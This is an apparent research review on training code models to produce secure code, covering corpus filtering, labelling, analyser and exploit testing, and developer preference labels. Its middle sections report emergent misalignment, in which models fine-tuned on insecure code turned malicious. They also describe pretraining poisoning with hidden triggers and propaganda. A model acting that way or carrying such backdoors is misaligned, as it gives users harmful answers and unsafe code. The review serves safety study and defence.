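Labelling keeps flawed code in the corpus but marks it, so the model can learn from its sound parts and still tell it apart from other code. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) has the best test of this on code. It scored code for style, not security, using a tool that counts violations of PEP 8, Python's style guide.

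They pretrained small models with 124 million parameters on 1.5 million Python files, about 3.3 billion tokens, and compared several methods, including these two:

- Filtering drops each file whose average score is below a threshold. The model makes more passes through the remaining files, so that the total amount of training stays the same. For each file *x* that remains, training maximises log π(*x*), where π is the probability the model gives to the file.
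- Conditional training keeps every file and puts a marker in front of each line, "good" if the line's score reaches a threshold and "bad" if not. Training maximises log π(*c*₁, *x*₁, …, *c*ₙ, *x*ₙ), where *x*ᵢ is a line and *c*ᵢ is its marker. When the model is in use, the prompt begins with the "good" marker.

On ordinary text, conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and did little harm to the model's other abilities. On Python, however, filtering produced the best style scores and was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining on HumanEval when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training did better than filtering on another measure of ability, which compares the model's output with that of a much larger Codex model. The experiment therefore does not show that labelling is better than deletion for code.

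Style is also a much easier target than security. A style checker can find nearly every violation from the text of the code, whereas security analysers miss many flaws. A style violation is usually on one line, but a vulnerability may depend on how data moves through several functions, so it is hard to decide which lines to label as bad.

Korbak and colleagues also tried adding labels for only the last half or last tenth of training, and both gave worse scores on every task than using labels from the start. For personal information such as email addresses, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half (lower is better). They report significant gaps for toxic text and personal information, but put less emphasis on the result for code style. This is the most direct support for treating the pretraining corpus instead of relying on fine-tuning, though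 it comes from very small models.

Labels can describe things other than quality. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put labels in front of documents, for instance to show which website they came from. Users could then choose a label to steer the output. In a code corpus, a label could record whether a file's project still receives updates, which can be checked without security analysis. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a label would make generated code more secure.

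### Whether a model needs to see flaws

A programmer who has never seen an SQL injection may not recognise one. If the same is true of models, deleting every flawed example could make them worse at finding vulnerabilities or at avoiding them.

The closest test uses harmful web text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on differently treated data, then taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It next fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems and measured how often each model still complied with harmful requests.

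| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Untreated web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Deleting everything but the safest text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Adding warning markers inside the unsafe passages lowered the rate further, to about 8 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent when the markers were introduced only during later fine-tuning.

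The 43.8 per cent figure does not apply directly to code. A model has to recognise a harmful request as a warning sign, but a request for a user lookup contains no such sign. The model only has to write the parameterised query by habit, and it could learn that habit without ever seeing the version that pastes input into the query. The argument for keeping flawed examples is stronger for models that review or repair code.

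Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to each token of the buggy and fixed lines. Judged by the lowest token probability in each line, the models favoured the fix in 77 to 79 per cent of the pairs where only the bug was in the corpus. This is a little evidence that a model may be able to recognise a good line it has never seen, but some of the other measures favoured the bug in the same cases. All the models had also seen plenty of other buggy code, so the study doesn't show what a model would recognise after learning only from clean code.

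No one seems to have tested this directly for vulnerabilities, although SafeCoder, a later fine-tuning method, uses vulnerable examples productively. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* suggests that labels may be a better choice than removing capabilities, which is a reasonable guess for a general-purpose model.

### When insecure code changes more than code

Insecure training examples can also affect how a model behaves outside coding. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished chat models on answers that contained vulnerable code. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code and also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because narrow training produces bad behaviour that the training data never showed.

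In two control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code requested for an educational reason. The code in the educational examples was still insecure, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that a model learns something about the kind of assistant that would give such an answer. An assistant seems malicious if it gives a user vulnerable code without saying so, but helpful if the user wanted the code for a security lesson.

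Later work supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes the same effect after training on bad answers in other fields and during reinforcement learning. The researchers found that a pattern of activity inside the model, which they call a "toxic persona", helped control the effect. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the effect.

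In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4.1 and tested a kind of label. They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure example during fine-tuning and left it out during testing. The general misbehaviour almost disappeared, but the models still wrote highly insecure code. Models trained on the educational version showed a similar pattern, so giving flawed code a purpose can prevent the general misbehaviour without making the code safer.

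A label may need to describe the exact habit that developers want to suppress. In a simpler experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of Spanish and French answers and labelled only the Spanish ones, with "You always speak in Spanish". Without the label, the model answered in French. This mixture is closer to a code corpus that contains both secure and insecure examples, with the insecure ones labelled. The result suggests that labels could work for vulnerabilities, but languages are much easier to tell apart than secure and insecure queries. Some instructions about the security of the code also still brought out misbehaviour in the models that Tan and colleagues had trained with labels.

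These experiments strengthen the case for checking fine-tuning data, where insecure answers can make up a whole dataset. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, because flawed code is a small minority of a corpus and rarely appears as an assistant's answer to someone who trusted it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of these personas by matching the internal patterns to a million web documents from a pretraining corpus. The matches were mostly stories about villains, domination and people doing harm. Deleting insecure code from a pretraining corpus would leave those stories in place, so it probably wouldn't prevent emergent misalignment.

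### Why a small share can still matter

A filter that removes most insecure code should weaken common insecure habits, but removing most of the documents an attacker has planted in the corpus won't necessarily weaken the attack. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models on corpora with planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Nearly the same small number of documents worked for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on 20 times more clean data than the smallest.

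The pretraining formula suggests why. It depends on the share of examples in a given context, so if a trigger appears only in the planted documents, they are all of the examples, however large the corpus is. Something similar could happen by accident. If the only public example of how to use an obscure library is insecure, a model has nothing better to copy, even though that file is a negligible share of the corpus. Counting flawed files, as Jahanshahi and Mockus do, doesn't reveal these cases.

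Planted text without a trigger seems to behave more like ordinary data, with a larger share having a larger effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted discussions made models favour one of two rival names. The smallest model's preference rose by 3 percentage points when planted text made up 0.001 per cent of the tokens, and by almost 19 points at 0.1 per cent. After the models were fine-tuned to follow instructions, about 40 per cent of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15 per cent in the two largest.

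Neither study tested insecure code, so neither shows that a few careless files can spoil a model. Shaukat's announcement of SonarSweep comes close to claiming this. It cites Anthropic research, apparently the gibberish experiment, as evidence that a small amount of malicious or poor-quality data can have a massive effect, and calls the effect of poor data "exponentially negative". The experiment supports the claim about malicious data but not the one about poor-quality data, because ordinary bad code has no hidden trigger and competes with good examples of the same task. A code analyser might also miss planted documents, since they need not contain code that breaks its rules.

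## Deciding whether a piece of code is secure

Cleaning the training data and changing the feedback both require judging whether each piece of code is secure, and the model learns to write whatever code is judged secure. Secure code has several definitions, and a program that meets one often fails another.

### Four definitions

Researchers and engineers count code as secure if:

1. it contains no weakness from a list such as the CWE,
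2. a static analyser raises no alert,
3. attacks on the running program fail, or
4. it follows the security rules of the project it belongs to.

If no outsider can supply the name to the user lookup function, nobody can exploit the version that pastes the name into the query, but that version still matches CWE-89 and Bandit may still warn about it. The parameterised version resists every injection attack and triggers no alert. But on a website where only administrators may look up other people, it lets any visitor read any record if nothing checks who is asking. The CWE also lists missing authorisation, so a careful reader could catch this flaw, but only after finding out who is supposed to have access.

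The first definition is closest to what most people mean by secure, but it is hard to apply in full because the catalogue has hundreds of entries. Studies that use it usually check each program for one weakness, as Pearce and colleagues did with Copilot.

The survey *SoK* describes a gradual move from the second definition to the third. Early benchmarks relied on analyser warnings and similar labels, while the newest run the program and attack it. The survey supports this change because an analyser's label depends on the checker, while an exploit test shows how the code itself behaves. Its experiments also compared programs with the defences that security guidelines recommend. Some programs blocked the attack in a way the guidelines did not list, and others appeared to follow the right guideline but remained exploitable.

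### Real vulnerabilities with the code cut out

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of analysers and exploits. It introduces CASE-Bench, a set of 145 tasks from 144 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, an expert took the last version of the project before the fix and removed the lines that the fix changed, typically about ten. The expert then described what the missing code should do, without mentioning any attack or defence, and a model had to write it.

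An automated system builds the project with the model's code, runs functional tests, and replays a known exploit. It looks for a visible effect, such as a memory error or an action that the attacker had no right to take. A program counts as secure if it passes the functional tests and the exploit has no such effect.

Yu and colleagues checked these tests unusually thoroughly. In all 145 tasks, both the vulnerable code and the repaired code passed the functional tests, and the exploit worked only on the vulnerable code. A reviewer who had not seen the official repair wrote a different secure version, which the tests accepted in 143 tasks, so they do not accept only copies of the official repair. After the researchers strengthened the tests for six tasks, code that refuses every request failed the functional tests in all 145.

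One task comes from libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads and writes images. A GIF file contains its width and height, and an attacker can set the width to zero. The library's GIF reader did not check for a zero width, which led to a division by zero. The task is to write code that reads the dimensions, and its description does not mention zero.

Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 this task with different selections of code from the rest of the project. With four of the selections, it wrote code that passed every functional test but failed on a zero-width GIF in every run. The fifth selection happened to include code for reading another image format, Targa, that rejects images with a zero dimension. GPT-5.4 copied that check, and the zero-width GIF exploit failed in every run.

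The exploit test gives a clear result here, but only because somebody already knew to try a width of zero. An analyser would have to connect the width in the file with a later division. A reviewer who knew how the project's other image readers treat zero could have spotted the flaw without an attack.

### Precision and recall

The experiment produced 28,984 programs that passed their functional tests, across six models and 19 ways of choosing the surrounding code. Yu and colleagues also checked these programs with two static analysers, CodeQL and Joern. They used queries for the specific weakness in each task, an advantage that a general filter would not have. The analysers' results still differed from the exploit's on 36.8 per cent of the programs.

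Two measures describe such errors. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are really exploitable, and recall is the share of exploitable programs that the analyser flags. Scaled down to 1,000 programs, the results were:

| | Exploit works | Exploit fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser raises an alert | 454 | 66 | 520 |
| No alert | 303 | 177 | 480 |
| Total | 757 | 243 | 1,000 |

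Precision is 454 / 520 = 0.87, and recall is 454 / 757 = 0.60. The measured base rate, the share of programs that are exploitable, is 76 per cent. It is this high because every task comes from a place where a programmer had already made the mistake.

A precision of 0.87 is only a modest improvement on flagging programs at random, which would give 0.76. A filter that keeps only programs without an alert would keep 480, and 303 of those (63 per cent) are still exploitable, compared with 76 per cent before filtering.

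Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 programs are exploitable, and that the analyser still flags 60 per cent of these and 27 per cent of the others, as it did in the experiment:

| Assumed base rate: 10% | Exploit works | Exploit fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser raises an alert | 60 | 243 | 303 |
| No alert | 40 | 657 | 697 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

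Recall is still 0.60, but precision falls to 60 / 303 = 0.20. The filter now deletes four harmless programs for every exploitable one, and lowers the exploitable share from 10 to 5.7 per cent. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably far below 27 per cent, because most functions contain nothing resembling a vulnerability. In the training set that Improta and colleagues cleaned, Semgrep found a security problem in only 1 per cent of functions. Even so, one can infer little about how a filter would perform on a training corpus from its precision on a benchmark full of flaws.

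The analysers did better on code that people had written. They missed 17 per cent of the original vulnerable versions, compared with 40 per cent of the exploitable programs from models. They wrongly flagged 13 per cent of the repaired versions. Some of the programs they missed checked the size of the input, but the limit was off by one, so the check looked defensive but didn't work. The higher error rates on model-written code matter more for feedback, which has to judge that code.

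The choice of test even changed which methods of selecting code looked best. The rankings of 13 methods by analysers and by exploits were only moderately similar, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 would mean identical rankings). Yu and colleagues conclude that using analysers alone would have favoured methods whose code "merely contains defensive patterns". A reward based on the same analysers would probably favour such code too. A later section describes what happens when a model trains against a flawed check.

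### A correct total can hide wrong verdicts

An analyser can get the overall share of secure programs right while misjudging many individual programs. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) examined 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written, criticised and revised, ten for each of 108 tasks. A trained reviewer checked every program for the one weakness its task targeted. A second reviewer independently checked 108 of the programs, and the two agreed almost perfectly.

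| | Share called secure | Verdicts that matched the reviewers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 61% | – | – | – |
| Semgrep | 60% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| CodeQL | 80% | 61% | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Semgrep's total was almost exactly right, while CodeQL's was far too high. But Semgrep's errors cancelled out. Its precision and recall imply that in every 100 programs, it missed about 18 of the 39 vulnerable ones and flagged about 19 of the 61 secure ones. Someone who called every program secure without reading it would have been right 61 per cent of the time. (The published precision and recall imply that about 63 per cent of Semgrep's verdicts and 68 per cent of CodeQL's were right, which doesn't quite fit the reported 65 and 61 per cent. Neither version makes the tools look reliable.)

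Errors that cancel out may do little harm in a study that only needs an average, but training uses each verdict, so every mistake deletes a good example, keeps a bad one or rewards the wrong answer. Counting a program as insecure only when both tools flagged it raised precision to 0.76 but lowered recall to 0.30. That might suit a repair service, which should avoid changing secure code, but it would leave most of the insecure programs in the training data.

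One of the missed programs was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com. It checked each address against a pattern, but one of the form `example.com@evil.com` may still pass. Browsers treat the part before the @ as a user name and go to evil.com. GPT-4o often offered this code as secure, and neither analyser flagged it.

Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers probably agreed so well because they only had to judge whether one named weakness was present. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experts whether programs had any vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task, and the experts agreed on only 33 of 50 programs. However, a program that passes the narrower check may still have other weaknesses.

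Other comparisons give very different recall figures. In Lunghi and colleagues' three Python benchmarks, recall ranged from 4 to 94 per cent, depending on the benchmark and the model. The analysers reached 94 per cent by flagging 90 per cent of all the working programs in that test. Flagged programs were only slightly more likely to be insecure than working programs overall (48 per cent compared with 46 per cent).

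In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) found much the same on a larger scale. On 899 tasks with security tests, analysers found the relevant weakness in 15 per cent of the working but insecure programs, and raised the same kind of alert on 12 per cent of the secure ones. The researchers explain that analysers are good at spotting dangerous code, such as a call to `eval`, which runs text as a program. But many vulnerabilities come from missing code, such as a check on the input, which leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

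### What an exploit test leaves out

Exploit tests give few false alarms, because a successful attack proves that the program has a vulnerability. But a program that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. For 40 of their tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote three variations of the exploit, for instance by encoding the malicious input differently. These variations succeeded against 7.3 per cent of the programs that had resisted the original exploit.

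It can also be hard to tell whether an attack succeeded. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark that tests security and function together, gives an example in which two programs receive a forbidden file path. The secure program rejects the path before it accesses any file. The vulnerable program opens the file and then fails for another reason. Both return nothing and exit normally, so a test that checks only the output cannot tell them apart.

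Some tests check the wrong thing. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) compares the tests in earlier benchmarks and describes a file-deletion test that checks for the expected error message but not whether the protected file is still there, so a program could delete the file, print the message and pass. By contrast, a test in the CWEval benchmark creates real files, runs the program and inspects what it returns. It also includes a deliberately unsafe program to confirm that unsafe code fails the test.

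General-purpose testing tools can't replace tests like these, because they mostly look for crashes. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) found that only two of twelve tools that adapt their tests to earlier results had a check designed for security. The other ten would detect a memory error that stops the program, but not a login page that lets in an unauthorized user.

Exploit tests are hard to use as a filter mainly because they take so much work to set up. Yu and colleagues needed several hours to rebuild the environment for a single old vulnerability. They could use only 144 of their 236 candidates, mostly because old code would no longer build or a published exploit no longer worked. Nobody could do this for the 583 million file versions in The Stack v2. Feedback is a more realistic use, because a developer can write a few thousand tasks with exploits once and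 reuse them for every answer the model produces.

### Judging a function without its callers

Both fine-tuning experiments described earlier filtered single functions. The TensorFlow Lite library once contained a function with this line:

```c
const int slice_size = input_size / num_splits;
```

The function crashes if another part of the program calls it with `num_splits` set to zero. This can't happen if every caller checks the value first. The function is the same in both cases, so no one can tell from its text whether the program is vulnerable.

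*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) measured how often a function's security depends on code outside it. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable. Only 151 contained the vulnerability, and recognising it always required information from outside the function, usually what its callers pass to it or how another function behaves. The researchers then examined 90 functions labelled secure, and for 82 of them they could imagine a program in which the function would be vulnerable.

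The 82 is weaker evidence than the 151. In C, the language of most of these functions, a careless caller can make almost any function crash by passing it an invalid memory address, whereas the 151 come from real repairs. However, the vulnerabilities were often memory errors, and Risse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other languages. The results are little help in judging a Python function that protects passwords with MD5.

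The datasets are also a problem for training a classifier to act as a filter or a reward, because a classifier can do well on them without analyzing what the code does. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appeared in a function. On one dataset it scored 0.86 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.96 for the best published system.

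CASE-Bench gives a rough idea of how much surrounding code a judge would need. Two experts sorted its tasks by what a secure solution depends on:

| What a secure solution needs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| General programming knowledge | 41 |
| A function or interface from the project | 67 |
| A rule specific to the project | 37 |

They also recorded where a programmer could learn each task's security requirements. In 38 tasks, the request and the file being edited were enough. In 99, the requirements were in other parts of the project, which the experts had marked. In the remaining 8, the requirements could not be inferred from any of these sources. A reward based on the exploit would penalize a model in those 8 tasks for failing to guess requirements it had not been given.

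Other benchmarks have the same fault. Rahman and colleagues found that 98 per cent of their tasks on unlimited use of resources (CWE-770) test for a limit that is not in the request. A model trained on such feedback could learn to add limits everywhere, whether or not users want them.

Giving the judge the whole project is rarely practical. The median project in CASE-Bench has 86,000 lines of code, and only 6 per cent fit into a 128,000-token prompt. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that adding surrounding code without choosing it carefully doesn't solve the problem either.

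A judge could instead give a conditional verdict, such as "crashes if `num_splits` is zero". *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) takes this approach and reports potential vulnerabilities with explanations. A conditional verdict is more accurate than a yes or no, and it would work well as a label in training data. To turn it into a decision for a filter or a reward, though, someone still has to find out whether the condition can occur.

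### Rules that exist only in the project

Access control shows why the fourth definition is necessary. OpenEMR, a medical records program, once let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. The permission OpenEMR should have required appears only in the code for a different page, and the pages most similar to the faulty one have no check.

Yu and colleagues collected 18 attempts at this task under each condition. With general security advice in the prompt, only one of the 18 was secure. Some programs checked only that the user was logged in, which didn't stop the attacker, who was logged in too. Others required administrator rights, which locked out the clinician who should have had access. When the prompt included the relevant code from the project, 12 were secure, and four others checked the permission only after processing the request. A tool that only looked for some kind of permission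 check could have approved many of the insecure programs.

In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) argues that benchmarks should measure whether code meets the security requirements that apply to it. Those requirements depend on the risk, so a hospital's database needs stricter ones than a hobby site. A low score on current benchmarks can mean either that the model could not write secure code or that nobody told it the requirements, and these problems need different fixes.

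One experiment added requirements from a security manual to the prompts for 28 tasks from BaxBench, a benchmark that attacks complete web applications. The share of working programs that resisted every exploit rose from 17 of 26 to 18 of 21, but the number rose by only one because fewer programs worked. The benchmark counted some programs as broken because they followed a sensible security rule. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the functional test signed up with `pass1`. Another refused to start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied.

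The study is small, with one attempt per task, and Farinha wrote the manual himself. He also didn't measure whether the programs met the requirements, so conformity remains a proposal. Conformity would be hard to use on public code, because someone would first have to work out the security rules of every project. Companies that train a model on their own code could apply it more easily, since they can write the rules down.

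Analyser rules can also contradict what a task requires. BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from outside its container, and Semgrep flags the setting that allows this. When Lunghi and colleagues passed the warning to their models, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. The applications were then unreachable, so the exploits failed. Without the functional tests, the failed exploits would have looked like an improvement in security.

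### Where a partial definition is enough

Simple filters don't need to judge every program correctly for weaknesses where the flaw is visible in the code itself and the safe alternative does the same job whoever calls the function. A query built by joining strings meets both conditions. An analyser can't always determine whether an attacker controls a value in the query, but a parameterised query works just as well in either case. A false alarm therefore does almost no harm, and the model still learns to use parameterised queries.

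| Weakness | Visible in the function? | Does the fix depend on other code? |
|---|---|---|
| SQL built by joining strings | Yes | No |
| An XML parser with unsafe defaults | Yes | Rarely |
| MD5 for passwords | Yes | Only if stored passwords already use it |
| Password hash without a salt | Only as something missing | Only if stored passwords already use it |
| Division by an unchecked value | Sometimes | Yes, on what callers pass |
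| No limit on resources | Only as something missing | Yes, on what the system can handle |
| Missing authorisation | Only as something missing | Yes, on who should have access |

Some evidence supports this reply. Lunghi and colleagues found that analyser warnings helped most when the fix was local. Replacing an unsafe XML parser did more good than harm in two of their three models. An analyser has little to match when code omits a salt (random data added to a password before hashing), but a short test can find the omission in any project. Rahman and colleagues' test hashes the same password twice and checks that the results differ.

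But even a standard security improvement can break a program. In an experiment in *SoK*, a model replaced AES-CBC encryption with the more secure AES-GCM. The task required the older format, so the rest of the program could no longer decrypt the data. Removing old encryption methods from training data is reasonable for new programs, but it could make a model worse at working with existing ones.

It's not clear what share of real vulnerabilities a partial definition covers. In CASE-Bench, 41 of 145 tasks need only general knowledge, and some of those involve memory errors that analysers often miss, so a partial definition probably covers less than 28 per cent of the vulnerabilities there. But these come from established projects, where reviewers may have already removed the easy ones, and new code by less experienced programmers may contain more easy ones. Models did worst in CASE-Bench on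 access control, where simple checks also help least. When they saw only the file they were editing, they wrote working and secure code in 2 per cent of attempts at access control, compared with 16 per cent for memory safety.

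## Asking developers to choose the more secure program

The simplest way to put security into the feedback is to show people two programs that do the same job and ask which one is more secure. Their choices then train a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. This only works if people notice the vulnerability, and in the main experiment on the question they usually missed it.

### Eighteen developers and 207 pairs

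*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 pairs of Python programs. In 660 pairs, one program is correct and the other fails a test. In 352 pairs, one is faster, and in 207, one is secure and the other vulnerable. The remaining 145 pairs are labeled only with which program developers would rather use.

The security pairs come from CyberSecEval, an earlier benchmark with 351 pieces of Python code in which static analysers had found a vulnerability. GPT-4o rewrote the code, and the researchers reran the analysers to confirm each fix, leaving 207 pairs. GPT-4o also wrote a new, neutral request for each pair, because the original request could favour the vulnerable program. One original request asked for a "SHA1 hash", an outdated method, and DeepSeek V2.5 preferred the insecure program because it matched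 the request.

Eighteen developers compared the programs, three to each pair. Nearly all had programmed for more than two years, but they were generalists. They could also call a pair a tie, and the majority view counted as the verdict. A tie earned half a point, the same as a coin toss earns on average. The paper reports the accuracy and the share of ties, from which the other columns follow:

| Question | Right | No difference | Wrong | Accuracy with ties as half | Right when they chose |
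|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is correct? | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 93% |
| Which is faster? | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% | 78% |
| Which is secure? | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% | 87% |

The developers rarely picked the vulnerable program, even though their accuracy was only 59.7 per cent. The majority judged one program more secure in 54 pairs and was right in 47 of them. In the other 153 pairs, the developers saw no difference in security.

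The developers also didn't seem to know that they were missing something. None of them reported low confidence on any kind of pair. For security, 81 per cent of the confidence ratings were "high" and the rest were "very high", so a company collecting such feedback couldn't find the bad labels by asking raters how sure they were.

In one pair, all three developers chose the vulnerable program. Both programs run the system command `ps` to look up a process by its number. The vulnerable one uses Python's `os.popen`, which passes the whole command to the shell as text, so a "process number" of `$(rm -rf *)` would delete files. This is the same mistake as pasting a name into an SQL query. The secure one uses `subprocess.run`, which starts `ps` directly and passes it the input as a plain value.

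### What a reward model would learn

The usual formula for learning from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each program a score *r* and assumes that people prefer program A to program B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a wider gap moves it closer to 0 or 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share *p* of the choices favour A, the best-fitting gap is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

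If the trainers break ties at random, the accuracies above become the shares of labels that favour the better program:

- Security: ln(0.597 / 0.403) ≈ 0.39
- Correctness: ln(0.849 / 0.151) ≈ 1.73

Liu and colleagues did not train a reward model on these human labels, so the gaps are only an illustration. The gaps are based on the assumptions that each majority verdict becomes one label, that the gap is the same in every pair of a given kind, and that the reward model can't tell easy pairs from hard ones. The last assumption is the least realistic. A capable reward model might learn a large gap for vulnerabilities that developers recognise and almost none for those they miss, and would then be no help with those vulnerabilities.

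RLHF normally balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, so a small gap in reward can still have a large effect if the penalty is weak. With the standard penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the secure version over the vulnerable one by e^(gap/β), where β is the penalty's strength. A gap of 0.39 multiplies the odds by about 1.5 when β is 1 and by about 50 when β is 0.1.

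Other preferences can outweigh the preference for security. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two programs 65 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 0.62, and the vulnerable version is shorter. If the two effects add up, the net gap favours the vulnerable version by 0.23. With β at 0.1, training then makes its odds about ten times higher. Stronger training therefore helps only if the security signal is larger than any competing preference.

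Throwing away the ties would raise the security gap to ln(47 / 7) ≈ 1.90, but it would also discard three quarters of the pairs, including most of the vulnerabilities that the developers missed. Another option is to forbid ties. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, forbade them when asking 73 experts to compare programs by style, because people tend to drift towards a neutral answer. If CodePrefBench had forbidden ties and its developers had got 60 per cent of the tied pairs right, slightly better than chance, their overall accuracy would have been 67 per cent. If they had guessed at random, it would have stayed at about 60 per cent.

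### What the verdicts cost

Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, or 23.4 person-minutes for all three. Liu and colleagues put the cost at about $6.10 a pair, using California's minimum wage. Each developer took about 9 minutes on security and efficiency pairs and 6.8 minutes on correctness pairs.

At the same wage, a security pair costs about $7. Only about a quarter of these pairs produced a choice, so each choice costs about $27. Experienced developers earn several times the minimum wage, and security specialists tend to earn even more.

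Preference training needs a lot of pairs. Liu and colleagues also introduced CodeFavor, which trains small models to compare programs, and used 62,236 pairs for it. At the average rate above, having three people compare each pair would have taken about 24,000 hours and cost about $380,000. Instead, the researchers had language models make the pairs. Some came from real changes to public code, with the later version marked as better, and others from a small model's drafts that a larger model had corrected. The next section covers whether these pairs can teach a code model to write securely.

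### Models that scored 99.5 per cent

Language models did far better than the developers on the same 207 security pairs. Mistral Large 2 scored 99.5 per cent, Llama 3.1 405B 99.0 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98.1 per cent. All three models date from 2024. The Llama model cost about a hundredth as much as the three developers. The developers did better on correctness, scoring 84.9 per cent against 68.9 per cent for the best model.

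The security result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a static analyser determined the correct answers. It flagged one program in each pair and passed the other, so running it again would score 100 per cent. To do nearly as well, a model mostly has to recognise functions widely known to be risky, such as `exec`, SHA-1 or `os.popen`, which its training data contains many warnings about. The pairs don't test whether a model can detect flaws that analysers miss, such as a missing permission check. GPT-4o also wrote all the fixes, so the secure programs may share a style that makes them easy to identify.

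The same weakness makes the human score harder to interpret. Some of the flagged code may have been harmless in context, like the MD5 label for a vehicle listing in Improta and colleagues' experiment. In those cases "equally secure" would be a defensible answer, but CodePrefBench gives it only half a point. This probably doesn't explain most of the 153 ties, but nobody tested the programs by attacking them.

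The models also had the advantage of instructions that asked for a definite answer. Those that still declared many ties did badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro called more than half of the pairs ties and scored 71.3 per cent. Gemma 2 9B called almost all of them ties and scored 52.7 per cent, but CodeFavor's training raised its score to as much as 96.6 per cent. This increase suggests that willingness to choose explains part of the difference between models, and perhaps between models and people.

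### What decides when both programs look secure

If developers see no difference in security, they will choose between programs for other reasons. The best evidence on those reasons comes from *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 111 Master's students and 14 professionals. After removing people who withheld consent or failed attention checks, they kept the responses of 93 people, including all the professionals.

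Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects: a path traversal, two infinite loops and an unsafe XML parser. For each one they compared two patches, one by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without knowing that models had written them. All the patches had passed the relevant tests and a manual review, so the experiment measures what people base their choice on when both patches appear to work, not whether they can tell a secure patch from an insecure one.

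Participants rated each patch on several five-point scales and then chose one. Four of the ratings helped to predict the 372 choices:

| Rating | Effect of a one-point lead on the odds of choosing that patch |
|---|---|
| It preserves the existing functionality | × 2.6 |
| I understand how it removes the vulnerability | × 2.5 |
| It removes the vulnerability | × 2.1 |
| It needs no further changes | × 1.9 |

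The statistical model behind these figures has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, so the effects can be read as rewards. A one-point lead on preserving functionality corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.97, and a one-point lead on removing the vulnerability to about 0.72. The gap between these figures is within the margin of error. People gave at least as much weight to understanding the fix as to believing it worked, and a model can make a fix easier to understand without making it safer.

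Participants' written explanations fit this. Security came up in 45 per cent of them and ease of understanding in 36 per cent. At the end, 86 per cent of participants said that readability had influenced their choices, and 82 per cent said that comments had. Training on such choices would probably teach a model to write tidy, well-commented patches. That's welcome if the patches also work, but the model would be rewarded for the comments even if they didn't.

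The professionals mentioned security in 27 per cent of their explanations, compared with 49 per cent for the students, and cared more about good coding practice. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals trusted the earlier tests and focused on other qualities. The experiment included only 14 professionals, too few to show much about what drove their choices, but a company that hires experienced developers as raters shouldn't assume that they will put security first.

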